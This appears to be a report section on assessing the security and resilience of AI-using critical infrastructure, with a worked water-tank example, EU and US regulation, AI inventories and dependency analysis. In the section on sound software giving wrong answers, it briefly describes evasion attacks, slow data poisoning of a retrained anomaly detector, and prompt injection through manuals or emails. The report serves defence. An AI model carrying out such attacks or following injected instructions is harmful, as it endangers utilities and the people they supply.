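# Security and Resilience Assessment of Critical Infrastructure That Uses AI

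## Industrial control systems, the AI in them, and the meaning of resilience

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot go without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, fuel, transport and hospitals. Computers run much of the equipment that provides these services. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office computing. An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run one physical process. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in the 2023 edition of its standard guide to securing OT that all sixteen sectors the US government counts as critical use OT.

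Operators of these services have been adding machine-learning models that forecast demand, identify failing pumps, advise control-room staff and in some cases adjust equipment directly. In *Concept Note*, an outline for planned NIST guidance on trustworthy AI in these sectors, Sheh and Stanley (2026) expect reliance on AI to grow in both office systems and OT.

A security and resilience assessment is a structured judgement about whether such a service would keep running if someone attacked its sensors, controllers or models, and how it would recover. The attack might come during a storm or alongside physical sabotage. An assessor first has to know how the process runs on an ordinary day, and a town's water tank can illustrate most of this.

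### One water tank

An imaginary tank on a hill supplies water to a town. It is six metres deep, with a floor of 100 square metres. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC is programmed to start the pump when the level falls to 3 metres and stop it when the level reaches 5. The pump delivers 200 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 120. The difference, 80 cubic metres, raises the level by 0.8 metres an hour, so the pump runs for two and a half hours, then stays off until the town draws the level back down to 3 metres.

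Engineers call this a closed loop because the pump changes the level, and the level determines what the pump does next. In an open loop, the pump would follow a fixed setting regardless of the level. In manual mode, a person would switch the pump on and off.

The loop can run unattended, but an operator usually watches the tank, perhaps from many miles away, on a screen that belongs to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In the typical layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds, for instance), logs the readings in a database called the historian, and can send new targets to the PLC, which does the switching on site.

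Loops can also be nested. An outer loop may set the 3 and 5 metre targets by working out how much water the town will use tomorrow and when electricity is cheap. A learned model fits easily into that outer loop, where it can affect when the pump runs without anyone changing the PLC's program.

Now suppose the sensor develops a fault and reads 1.5 metres too low. The PLC will keep the pump running until the reading reaches 5 metres, which would require a real depth of 6.5 metres. The tank is only 6 metres deep, so it overflows even though the PLC and the pump are working as designed.

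Safety instrumented systems exist for this situation. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and means of acting on the equipment, and it forces the process into a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST associates full systems of this type with chemical, refinery and nuclear plants. On a water tank, a float switch that cuts power to the pump at 5.6 metres could do the same job. The switch is useful because it doesn't rely on the faulty level sensor. If it did, it would let the tank overflow too. Older designs kept the safety system entirely separate from the control system. Some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, which is convenient for the operator but means an assessor also has to check whether the safety system is still independent.

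A float switch protects only against overflow. If the sensor instead reads 3 metres too high, the PLC will not start the pump until the tank is empty, a little over four hours after the level stood at 5 metres. The town runs out of water without the switch ever tripping.

### Where the AI sits

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort the equipment in and around a plant by its distance from the physical process. Level 0 is the machinery, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the fullest official treatment of AI in this setting, uses the same model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, including the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The table shows one AI use from the guidance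 for each level, alongside the waterworks example.

| Purdue level | At the waterworks | One use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump, valves | Readings that serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | A small pre-trained model, running on the controller, that flags abnormal behaviour |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA system and operator screen | A model that looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
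| 3: site-wide supervision | The historian | A model that predicts when pumps will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning, purchasing, billing | Language models and agents that speed up business processes |

The agencies list established and potential uses together, so the table shows where AI can be used but not how much of it utilities use today.

The levels also serve as security boundaries. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer on the business network cannot connect directly to the SCADA system or the PLC. Some operators also install a one-way gateway, which can let readings out but nothing back in.

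AI is hard to fit into this arrangement because the data originate at the bottom, while the computing power tends to sit at the top or in a supplier's cloud. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. A maintenance model that only receives exported readings cannot reach the pump, but if it also has a return path for adjusting pump speeds, the business network gains a route to level 0. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing access to the OT network.

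### Predictors, controllers, language models and agents

The US legal definition of AI that CISA adopts is broad enough to include statistical formulas and even the hand-written switching logic inside a PLC, which engineers have used for decades. The agencies concentrate on machine learning, language models and agents because these raise harder safety and security questions. Here, "AI component" means a model learned from data, or an agent built on one, whose output informs or controls the process. A model that picks the two numbers in the tank's 3-and-5-metre rule is an AI component, but the rule itself is not.

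Predictive models, the most familiar type, take in readings and return a number or a label, such as a forecast of tomorrow's demand or a warning that a pump is vibrating abnormally. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a workshop report that infrastructure companies have used prediction and anomaly detection tools for many years, while generative AI and agents are recent.

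A learned controller returns an action. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and comes to favour those that score well. A controller for the tank might learn to fill it at night, when electricity is cheap, and use the stored water during the morning peak. CISA urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

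Language models take in text and produce text. In a control room, one might summarise the night shift's log or find the right page of a pump manual. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers, and the models sometimes produce plausible but false statements. CISA and its partners write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

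An agent is a model that can take actions. It might query the data historian, detect that a pump is drawing too much current, open a work order and move the pumping schedule to another unit. The damage a misled agent can do depends largely on the permissions its owner has granted.

These labels are less useful to an assessor than knowing how the system is connected. A demand forecast that a planner reads each morning is advice. If the utility feeds the same forecast automatically into the outer loop, the forecast controls the pump, even though the supplier can still correctly call it a forecasting product. An assessor can therefore learn more by tracing the path from the model's output to the equipment and checking whether it includes a person or a fixed limit.

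Official guidance does not yet fully cover these developments. NIST began revising its OT guide with a *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), which proposed new or expanded material on AI, machine learning and digital twins, which are simulations updated to match a real plant.

### Why office security does not transfer

Many of the usual security measures in office computing are unavailable in industrial control systems. The clearest difference is the risk of physical harm. An office breach generally leads, at worst, to a loss of data or money, whereas a controller that operates incorrectly can flood a street, wreck a generator or kill someone. NIST therefore puts human safety first in operational technology (OT), followed by protection of the process, and rules out any security measure that impairs safety. For example, locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts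 department but may be dangerous in a control room during an emergency.

The equipment is also old. NIST puts the life of office components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Many controllers lack the memory or processing power for modern protections, and some lack encryption, error logging or password protection. Many processes run continuously, so staff have to plan outages days or weeks ahead and may not be able to reboot equipment. Installing a software patch takes longer than in an office because both the supplier and the plant must first test it thoroughly, and sometimes the plant must revalidate the whole system.

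This is hard to reconcile with AI. A learned model can lose accuracy as the process moves away from the conditions in its training data, a problem known as drift. New pumps, a new housing estate or a dry summer could each cause drift at our waterworks. The usual remedy is retraining, but that changes the software, and OT practice is to test changed software at length before using it in the plant. The operator can update often and test less, or test properly and run an outdated model in the meantime. Neither choice is clearly right. Frequent updates seem tolerable for a model that only advises on maintenance. For one that sets pump targets, testing properly before each update looks safer, provided somebody is measuring how much accuracy the current model has lost.

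### Security, safety, reliability and resilience

People use security, safety, reliability and resilience almost interchangeably, but an assessment that does so will go wrong. CISA defines security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. Safety is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, damage to equipment or property, or harm to the environment. (AI companies use "AI safety" much more broadly, to cover issues such as bias and harmful content, but the agencies expressly exclude that sense.) Reliability is the steady delivery of normal service under the conditions the designers expected. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss of service during a disruption and recover from the disruption.

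Attacks on water utilities in the United States in the summer of 2026 showed how the four differ. The attackers targeted PLCs that utilities had left reachable from the internet. CISA reported that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The agency counted more than 100 systems attacked in July, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. Unnamed sources in ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) named Iran as the prime suspect, though officials had not confirmed this when the story appeared on August 4.

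Security failed wherever an intruder changed a password, but the consequences varied widely. The Michigan State Police told ABC News that all the state's systems "continued to operate safely" and that local operators had dealt with the problems. Utilities elsewhere reported effects that included loss of pressure and flooding, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Low pressure is a safety risk because untreated ground water can seep into the pipes, and a boil-water notice is the usual precaution. Even so, officials had found no evidence that the attacks compromised the safety of drinking water, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The summary also reports that more than 30 community systems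 were attacked in Minnesota alone.

So a utility's security could fail completely while its customers stayed safe and supplied. The outcome depended largely on what the hijacked PLC did, such as whether it only monitored equipment or controlled it. The FBI also names the ability to switch to manual operation as a factor, and that ability is a large part of what resilience means in practice.

The reverse case, a reliable plant with little resilience, is harder to spot. A waterworks may have ten years of unbroken service and no known intrusion, even though the last employee who could run the pumps by hand retired in year six. Normal operation will not reveal this weakness. An AI component can make the problem worse. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

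Safety and reliability can also conflict. If the tank's float switch sticks in the tripped position, it will keep the pump off indefinitely. The tank won't flood, but everyone it supplies will be without water within hours. Engineers generally accept some false trips in exchange for protection, but an attacker who can provoke them can use the safety equipment to stop the service.

These attacks hit ordinary controllers and did not depend on any weakness in a learned model. They are a useful baseline because a utility that could not cope with a locked PLC is unlikely to cope better with a subtler problem.

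### Combined attacks and spreading failures

Here, a hybrid threat is a hostile campaign that combines cyber attack with physical sabotage, or that exploits physical stress such as severe weather. The harm depends heavily on timing. False readings from a hilltop tank are a nuisance on a mild day, when a technician can drive up and look. During an ice storm, the road may be closed and the spare crew may be out on other calls. Manual operation, which saved some utilities in 2026, then depends on people who cannot get there.

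In a cascade, each failure causes another by overloading equipment, disabling it or cutting off the information needed to run it. NIST gives an example from the power grid. A fault in a microwave communications network damages no electrical equipment, but it cuts the SCADA system off from the equipment it supervises. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a transmission substation loses power. The resulting imbalance causes widespread blackouts, which may affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment works that depend on the grid.

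### Sound software, wrong answer

People usually think of a cyber attack as an intruder altering software or settings, as happened in the 2026 water attacks. Defenders guard against this with passwords, network boundaries and checks that the program on a machine matches the one its supplier released. AI components still need all of these protections, as CISA points out, but the protections are no longer enough.

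A model's output can be written as *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *f* is the program and *x* is the input it receives during operation, such as tank levels, flows and weather. Training sets the parameters *θ* using the data *D*. A software integrity check covers *f* and can cover the stored file that holds *θ*, but it does not test whether *x* or *D* is accurate. Someone who can alter *x* or *D* can therefore change *y* while every file on the machine remains exactly as the supplier shipped it or the utility's own training run produced it.

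In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a model's inputs during operation so that it gives a wrong answer or raises no alarm. Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. For example, a utility might retrain its anomaly detector every month on the latest readings from the historian, while an attacker raises the recorded tank levels by a few centimetres at a time over half a year. Each month's model may accept the new pattern as normal, and by the end the detector could treat a badly wrong reading as routine without anyone having broken into it. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in a document the model reads, such as an equipment manual or an incoming email, makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's.

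False sensor readings are a danger with or without AI. The tank's PLC acted on a faulty sensor even though its software was sound. But an engineer can read the PLC's rule in a minute, say which wrong reading would cause which wrong action, and place a float switch accordingly. A learned model may combine hundreds of readings through parameters that no one wrote by hand, so small changes spread across many inputs may shift its output while each reading looks plausible by itself. If the model retrains on plant data, anyone who can write to that data can also influence its behaviour, whereas the PLC's rule changes only when a person edits it.

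Non-malicious drift can produce the same symptoms as an attack. A demand forecast that runs ten per cent low in August may reflect an attack, a broken flow meter or an unusually hot month. CISA lists longer recovery times among the effects of models whose reasoning is hard to follow. One reason for the delay is that staff have to work out what went wrong before they know what to repair. Restoring the software from a backup, the standard remedy after an intrusion, will not help if the false readings are still arriving or if the backup was made after the poisoning began.

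## Setting the scope: legal duties, AI components and dependencies

An assessor cannot test every sensor, model and contract in a utility, so they must first decide what the assessment covers. The law sets part of the scope by requiring some operators to study particular risks and report particular incidents. To set the rest, the assessor needs a list of the AI components in use and a map of what depends on them. The legal duties are the easier place to start, although they leave out much of the AI.

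### Physical rules, cyber rules and the gap between them

In the European Union, two directives of December 2022 set the main duties. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) applies to "critical entities", which are organisations that a national government has identified as providers of essential services. They must be able to prevent, withstand and recover from disruptions, and the European Parliament's *Resilience of critical entities* (2022), an official summary, includes hybrid threats among the causes. The other directive, NIS2, concerns the security of network and information systems, mainly in medium-sized and large organisations in many listed sectors. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* (2022) extends the NIS2 duties to every critical entity under CER, so a waterworks that its government has designated as critical must comply with both directives.

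The CER deadlines are only now starting to apply to operators. Member states had to apply the directive from 18 October 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2022/2557* (2022), but they had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities and then a month to notify each one. Springlex's *Article 12 Risk assessment by critical entities* (2022) gives an entity nine months from that notice to complete a risk assessment and requires a new one at least every four years. A waterworks notified in mid-August 2026 would have to complete its first assessment by mid-May 2027. The assessment must cover all relevant natural and man-made risks, including accidents, floods and sabotage, as well as the entity's dependence on other sectors.

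NIS2 sets no such cycle. It requires security measures in proportion to the risk. The text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* bases these measures on an "all-hazards approach", so they must cover a flooded server room as well as an intruder. EdLaw's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations* lists ten minimum measures, including supply-chain security.

Each directive also has its own reporting deadlines. Under CER, an entity must send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident that significantly disrupts its service or could do so, followed by a detailed report within a month where relevant (Springlex, *Article 15 Incident notification*, 2022). NIS2, in the text that Springlex (2022) reproduces, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. The early warning should indicate, where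 applicable, whether the operator suspects a malicious act, but a utility whose tank is empty on the first day of a storm may not yet know the cause.

Article 1 of the CER Directive excludes matters covered by NIS2 but requires governments to coordinate the two. Both directives formally cover a broad range of hazards, but problems arise when separate teams write their own assessments for different authorities.

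For the tank on the hill, the CER team considers an ice storm that closes the road for ten hours and finds no loss of service, because the PLC runs the pump unattended. The NIS2 team considers a falsified level reading and also finds no loss of service, because a technician can drive up within the hour and start the pump by hand. Each assessment relies on something that the other team's event would remove. If both events happen on the same night, the tank runs dry in a little over four hours and nobody can reach it for almost six hours more.

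Neither directive prevents a utility from studying the two events together. Article 12 of CER lets an entity reuse risk assessments it has made under other laws, so one list of scenarios can serve both directives. But neither directive explicitly requires a shared list, and official coordination is uneven. *Cyber–Physical Resilience* (Longo, Aghazadeh Ardebili and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research and the EU rules, identifies gaps in harmonisation, enforcement and liability under the two directives.

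An assessor should also read the current national law before relying on a deadline, because directives take effect through national statutes, which differ. The European Commission also proposed amendments to both directives in November 2025. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025) marks up the proposed changes to CER, and its *NIS 2 Directive* (2025) marks up those to NIS2.

### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

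CER and NIS2 apply to operators whatever technology they use, while the EU AI Act regulates the technology itself and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) lists these duties as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the system's users and human oversight. Article 15 of the Act adds accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, protection against data poisoning and evasion. A utility would want most of these measures for any model that affects its pumps, even if the Act does not class it as high-risk.

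In infrastructure, the high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined "safety component" in July. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

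The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026, before the new definition became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the draft adds the condition that the organisation deploying the system must be a designated critical entity under CER. The same model can therefore be high-risk at one waterworks but not at another. The supplier may not know whether its system is high-risk, since operators need not disclose their designation. Operators can instead write the high-risk requirements into their purchasing documents.

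The Commission's examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how finely it distinguishes high-risk systems from others. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, and so is a system that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. A system that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, because the Commission regards it as one precaution among several. Energy-demand forecasting is not high-risk either, provided that other systems handle the core safety functions.

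One example is a model that forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Service Desk accepts that an error could mislead grid staff and traders, affect stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it places the model outside the high-risk category on the grounds that it has no direct link to potential harm. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which also covers components whose failure endangers people. A blackout can endanger people, so the classification probably depends on how direct the danger has to be, which the definition does not specify.

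Components used solely for cybersecurity are also outside the category. The Service Desk's example is a tool that monitors a grid's communication networks and alerts security staff, but operates independently of the systems that control the grid. An assessor should check that the tool is in fact independent, because some security tools can block suspicious traffic. If such a tool wrongly cut the link between a control centre and its substations, the operator could no longer monitor the equipment there, just as if an attacker had cut the link. The assessment should include any tool that can do this, even if the high-risk duties don't apply to it.

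None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date for infrastructure AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that is a safety component in certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because OT equipment stays in service so long, a privately owned utility could operate an exempt model well into the 2030s. It is worth asking a lawyer early whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

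The guidelines are not binding, and Mayer Brown (2026) still described them as a draft at the end of July. The technical standards that would show suppliers how to comply are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

The high-risk classification determines which documents a supplier will eventually have to provide, but it is a poor guide to which models could stop the service. In the Commission's example, a demand forecaster is not high-risk. An assessment limited to high-risk systems would therefore miss a forecaster that sets pump levels automatically, even though it could leave a town short of water.

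### The United States, and the technical standards

The United States has no equivalent of CER that spans all sectors. The electricity grid has the most developed binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become enforceable once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. They apply to the bulk power system, meaning large generators, transmission lines and the centres that control them, but not to most local distribution networks.

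The CIP standards have no category for learned models, so a model comes under them only if the computer it runs on does. The main test is whether a device's loss, degradation or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes of when the device was needed. A learned controller that adjusts generators in real time would probably meet this test, but a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand usually would not, even though a bad forecast could leave the grid short of generators the next afternoon.

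CIP-010, the standard on managing changes, has required operators to keep a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. A monthly retraining run might alter a forecasting model's behaviour without changing any of these, so an operator could satisfy the wording of the standard and still have no record of when the model changed.

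Among the grid rules, CIP-014 covers physical attacks on the most important transmission substations, while separate standards cover computer systems and cyber incidents. Operators must report a cyber incident within an hour of determining that it meets the CIP-008 threshold, compared with 24 hours under EU rules. The regulator approved CIP-015 in June 2025. From October 2028, the standard will require operators to monitor for unusual activity inside their protected networks, starting with control centres. Some operators will probably buy machine-learning anomaly detectors for this, which also belong in an AI inventory.

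American water utilities have a lighter but more unified duty. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risk and resilience every five years. A single assessment covers both malicious acts and natural hazards, and includes computer systems, which makes it a better starting point for combined events than two separate assessments. But the utility only has to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that it has completed the assessment, and the law sets no minimum level of resilience. Pipelines have their own binding security directives. The main federal guidance for AI in OT, a set of principles from CISA and its partners, is voluntary.

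Assessors in Europe and North America also use two technical references, IEC 62443 and NIST SP 800-82. IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for securing industrial control systems, with separate parts for operators, service providers and equipment makers. Operators who follow it divide a plant into zones of assets with shared security needs and control the "conduits" through which zones communicate. They give each zone a target security level from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against a skilled attacker with extensive resources). IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

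Two of its system requirements partly address the problems of a learned model. One requires the control system to check the syntax and content of inputs that affect the process. This check would catch a tank level of minus 40 metres but may miss a reading that is 1.5 metres too low, because the value is still plausible. The other requires outputs to go to a predetermined state if an attack makes normal operation impossible. That requirement is a sound basis for a fallback, but someone still has to notice that the model has gone wrong. No part of the family sets out how to test a learned model against evasion or poisoning.

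NIST SP 800-82, NIST's guide to operational technology (OT) security, explains how to manage risk, design networks and adapt general security controls to industrial equipment. The current edition, from 2023, contains no procedure for testing learned models and does not yet include the additions on AI that NIST has proposed.

CISA observes that current international AI standards, in turn, suit office systems better than OT, and it points operators to several documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute while the field develops. An assessor therefore has to combine OT and AI standards, using IEC 62443 or SP 800-82 for the plant and separate tests for its AI models.

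### Whether the job needs a model

When a utility removes an AI component, nobody has to test it, update it or recover from its failure. For that reason, CISA advises operators to ask first whether AI suits the job better than other technology and whether an established technology would already do it. The comparison should cover security, complexity, cost and safety as well as performance.

The waterworks can make this comparison with arithmetic. The town uses 2,880 cubic metres of water a day. Suppose a plain rule, "the same as this day last week", is wrong about the daily total by 6 per cent on average, and a learned forecaster is wrong by 4 per cent. In a tank with a floor of 100 square metres, those errors change the water level by about 1.7 and 1.2 metres over a whole day. Both are smaller than the 2 metres between the pump's start and stop levels. The PLC also reads the real level and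 corrects for the error during the day.

So the better forecast does little to keep the town supplied. Its main benefit is that the utility can run the pump when electricity is cheap, and the utility can weigh that saving against the cost of securing a cloud connection and a model that changes every month. Averages can mislead, so it would be worth comparing the two methods again on the hottest week of the year. If the plain rule fails badly that week and the model does not, the case for the model is stronger.

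CISA illustrates the exercise with a fictional operator that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator must cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and data transfers must use no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth. Setting such targets in advance is good practice because it lets the operator see whether the project has failed. But the example names only one risk, replacing equipment too early. It is surely more dangerous if the model gives no warning and the generator fails. The example also does not compare AI with a cheaper method, such as an alarm set at a fixed vibration level, even though the surrounding guidance recommends considering established alternatives.

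### Taking the inventory

For the components that remain, CISA recommends an inventory of the AI and everything that relies on it. Starting from the equipment is more reliable than using purchasing records, which miss too much. For each pump, valve and breaker, the assessor asks what can change its behaviour, then what can change that, and continues upstream until reaching people, sensors or outside companies. In a second pass, the assessor looks for models that influence staff rather than equipment, such as a fault detector or a chatbot that helps operators find procedures.

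Some of the AI will have arrived without anyone at the utility asking for it. A pump maker might add a learned "efficiency mode" in a routine firmware update, and the purchase order from six years ago will not mention it. CISA gives the example of built-in models that predict how grid frequency will move, and expects future devices to use AI for modifying control. Three checks can help to find it:

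- Ask every OT supplier in writing which products contain learned models, where the models run and whether the operator can turn them off.
- Read the release notes for firmware and software updates since the last assessment.
- Look at the plant's outgoing network connections, since some built-in AI has to contact its maker's cloud.

A supplier can also provide a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. CISA recommends requesting one, but the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so the list might include a machine-learning library but not the source of the training data. The contract has to cover what the list omits. CISA suggests terms that require the supplier to disclose AI features, let the operator control when they are on, and warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. It also suggests asking whether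 the product can work without a constant internet connection. If a supplier will not answer, the assessor should enter "unknown" in the inventory and assume the less favourable answer until the facts are known.

Each entry records the component's inputs, training data, supplier, update path, outputs, authority and fallback. Authority is the field that people most often get wrong. It has three levels:

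- A component that *reports* describes the process, as when a detector announces that a pump is vibrating.
- A component that *recommends* proposes an action, and nothing happens until a person accepts it.
- A component that *acts* changes the equipment's behaviour without anyone's approval.

A component acts if its output would still change what the equipment does with nobody in the control room. The assessor should also check how staff use the output in practice. If operators accepted 498 of the last 500 recommendations within a few seconds each, their approval offers little protection, and it is safer to assess the component as one that acts. Even a component that only reports can have more influence than its label suggests. For example, if a utility cancels its weekly pump inspections because it relies on a detector, staff may look at the pump only when the detector raises an alarm.

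The table shows an inventory entry for the waterworks' demand forecaster, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the demand forecaster |
|---|---|
| Job | Predicts the town's hourly water use for the next 24 hours; runs nightly at 02:00 |
| Inputs | Outlet flow meter and tank level sensor, both through the historian; an outside weather forecast |
| Training data | The last three years of readings in the historian |
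| Supplier | An outside company, which runs the model in a rented cloud |
| Update path | The supplier retrains and replaces the model each month without telling the plant |
| Outputs | 24 hourly demand figures, from which a scheduling program calculates the pump's start and stop levels |
| Authority | Acts: the new levels go to the PLC without approval, but the PLC rejects a start level below 2.5 metres or a stop level above 5.3 |
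| What relies on it | The pump schedule and the utility's electricity purchases |
| Fallback | The fixed 3 and 5 metre levels, which the PLC restores if no schedule arrives by 04:00; last tried 14 months ago |

An assessor can identify three problems from the entry before running any tests. The fallback starts only when the schedule fails to arrive, so the plant will use a badly wrong forecast that arrives on time. Because of the update path, a model tested in May could be replaced by June. The training data and the daily inputs come from the same historian, so one intruder there could corrupt both.

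However wrong the forecast is, the PLC will signal the pump to start by the time the measured level falls to 2.5 metres. At that level, 250 cubic metres remain, enough for about two hours of average use if the pump fails to start. This protection depends on the level sensor being right and the limits staying unchanged. The inventory should therefore record who can change the limits and who can switch the scheduler between automatic and manual approval.

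Fourteen months is a long time to leave a fallback untried, particularly if the staff have changed. At this stage the assessor only needs to record when it was last tried and can leave a new trial for the recovery tests.

### Drawing the dependencies

A dependency graph shows how the components listed individually in the inventory can fail together. It consists of labelled points and arrows, and an arrow from A to B means that B can fail, or give a wrong result, if A does. The points include sensors, models, controllers, data stores, network links, power supplies, suppliers, people and any roads that technicians need.

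To draw the diagram, the assessor starts with the service, here water reaching the town, and works backwards. At each point, the assessor finds out what it needs to run, what information it uses, and who can change it. Those who can change it include suppliers, who issue updates; ordinary plant diagrams tend to omit both. The assessor also marks whether each point needs all of its inputs or only one. For example, a pump needs both electricity and a start command, but a PLC with a fallback can use either the forecast-based levels or the fixed ones.

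Those marks turn the drawing into simple logic. Let *L* mean that the level sensor is wrong, *W* that the flow meter is wrong and *C* that the supplier's cloud is down. Forecast-led pumping can fail through any of the three, because the PLC still needs the level reading to know when to switch. The fixed-level fallback fails only if *L* does. Writing ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the waterworks loses both methods when

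(*L* ∨ *W* ∨ *C*) ∧ *L* = *L*.

The main method and the fallback depend on the same level sensor, so a bad reading causes both to fail. The fallback does protect the town from a bad forecast or a lost cloud connection.

Now add a technician who can drive to the tank, read a mechanical gauge on its side and run the pump by hand. Let *R* mean that the road is closed and *G* that the gauge is broken. All three methods fail only when

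*L* ∧ (*R* ∨ *G*).

A service's minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that stop it. Leaving aside the pump, the PLC and the power supply, which the first two methods share, the waterworks now has two minimal cut sets: a wrong level-sensor reading with a closed road, and a wrong level-sensor reading with a broken gauge. The first is the ice-storm event that the separate CER and NIS2 assessments missed. If the technician relied on the control-room screen instead of the gauge, the third method would add nothing, because the screen shows the same sensor's reading.

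A real utility has far too many components for anyone to find the cut sets by hand, but software can find them once the graph exists. Completing the graph is harder. The analysis will miss any dependency left out of the graph, and the missing ones tend to be shared. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a model, supplier, data source or weakness.

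To help find shared dependencies, the assessor sorts the inventory by supplier and looks for repeated names, then does the same for inputs, training data, update paths and hosting. Two waterworks might use forecasters from one company, or a leak detector and the system meant to check it might read the same flow meter. Different brand names are only weak evidence of independence, since two suppliers may rent the same cloud, buy the same weather forecast or build on the same underlying model. NIS2 requires operators to consider the security of their direct suppliers, but a shared model or cloud may be two or three contracts away. CISA's advice to find out where a supplier's models come from and where they run is therefore worth following even for minor products.

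A calculation from reliability engineering shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose that each of two plants has a forecaster that fails on one day in a hundred, so *p* = 0.01. If the failures were independent, both would fail on the same day with probability *p*², or once in 10,000 days. Now suppose that a fraction *β* of failures comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty update that reaches both plants. The probability becomes roughly

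*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *β* = 0.1, this is about 0.0011, or about once every 900 days. When a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, a double failure is eleven times as likely.

Engineers can estimate *β* for pumps and valves from decades of failure records. Learned models have no comparable history, so any figure for them is largely a guess. The formula also covers only accidental failures. An attacker who controlled the supplier's update system could mislead both plants on the same day, however rarely both fail by accident. For hostile events, it is safer to assume that everything that depends on a shared supplier can fail at once.

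Utilities can weaken some of these links fairly cheaply. Two plants with the same forecaster can install its updates two weeks apart, so that staff at the first have a chance to discover a faulty update before the second installs it. The tank could have a second level sensor of a different make, wired to the PLC without passing through the historian, with an alarm if the two readings differ by more than a few centimetres. Replacing one plant's supplier costs more, and may achieve little if the new supplier's model runs in the same cloud as the old one.

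## Choosing the attackers and combined events to plan for

A dependency graph shows which failures could together stop a service, but not which of them an attacker or a storm is likely to cause. Past attacks are the best place to start, because investigators can say how the intruders got in, what they damaged and what kept the service running.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell with snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction, and concludes that one group carried out all of them.

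Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, usually with nobody on site. A remote terminal unit in the substation sends readings to the local grid operator and passes the operator's commands to the substation's equipment. The attackers got in through internet-facing remote-access equipment that did not require multi-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. The attackers corrupted the software on some remote terminal units and deleted files on others. They wiped several operator computers and gave other devices unreachable network addresses, apparently to slow repairs. In two cases, they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults.

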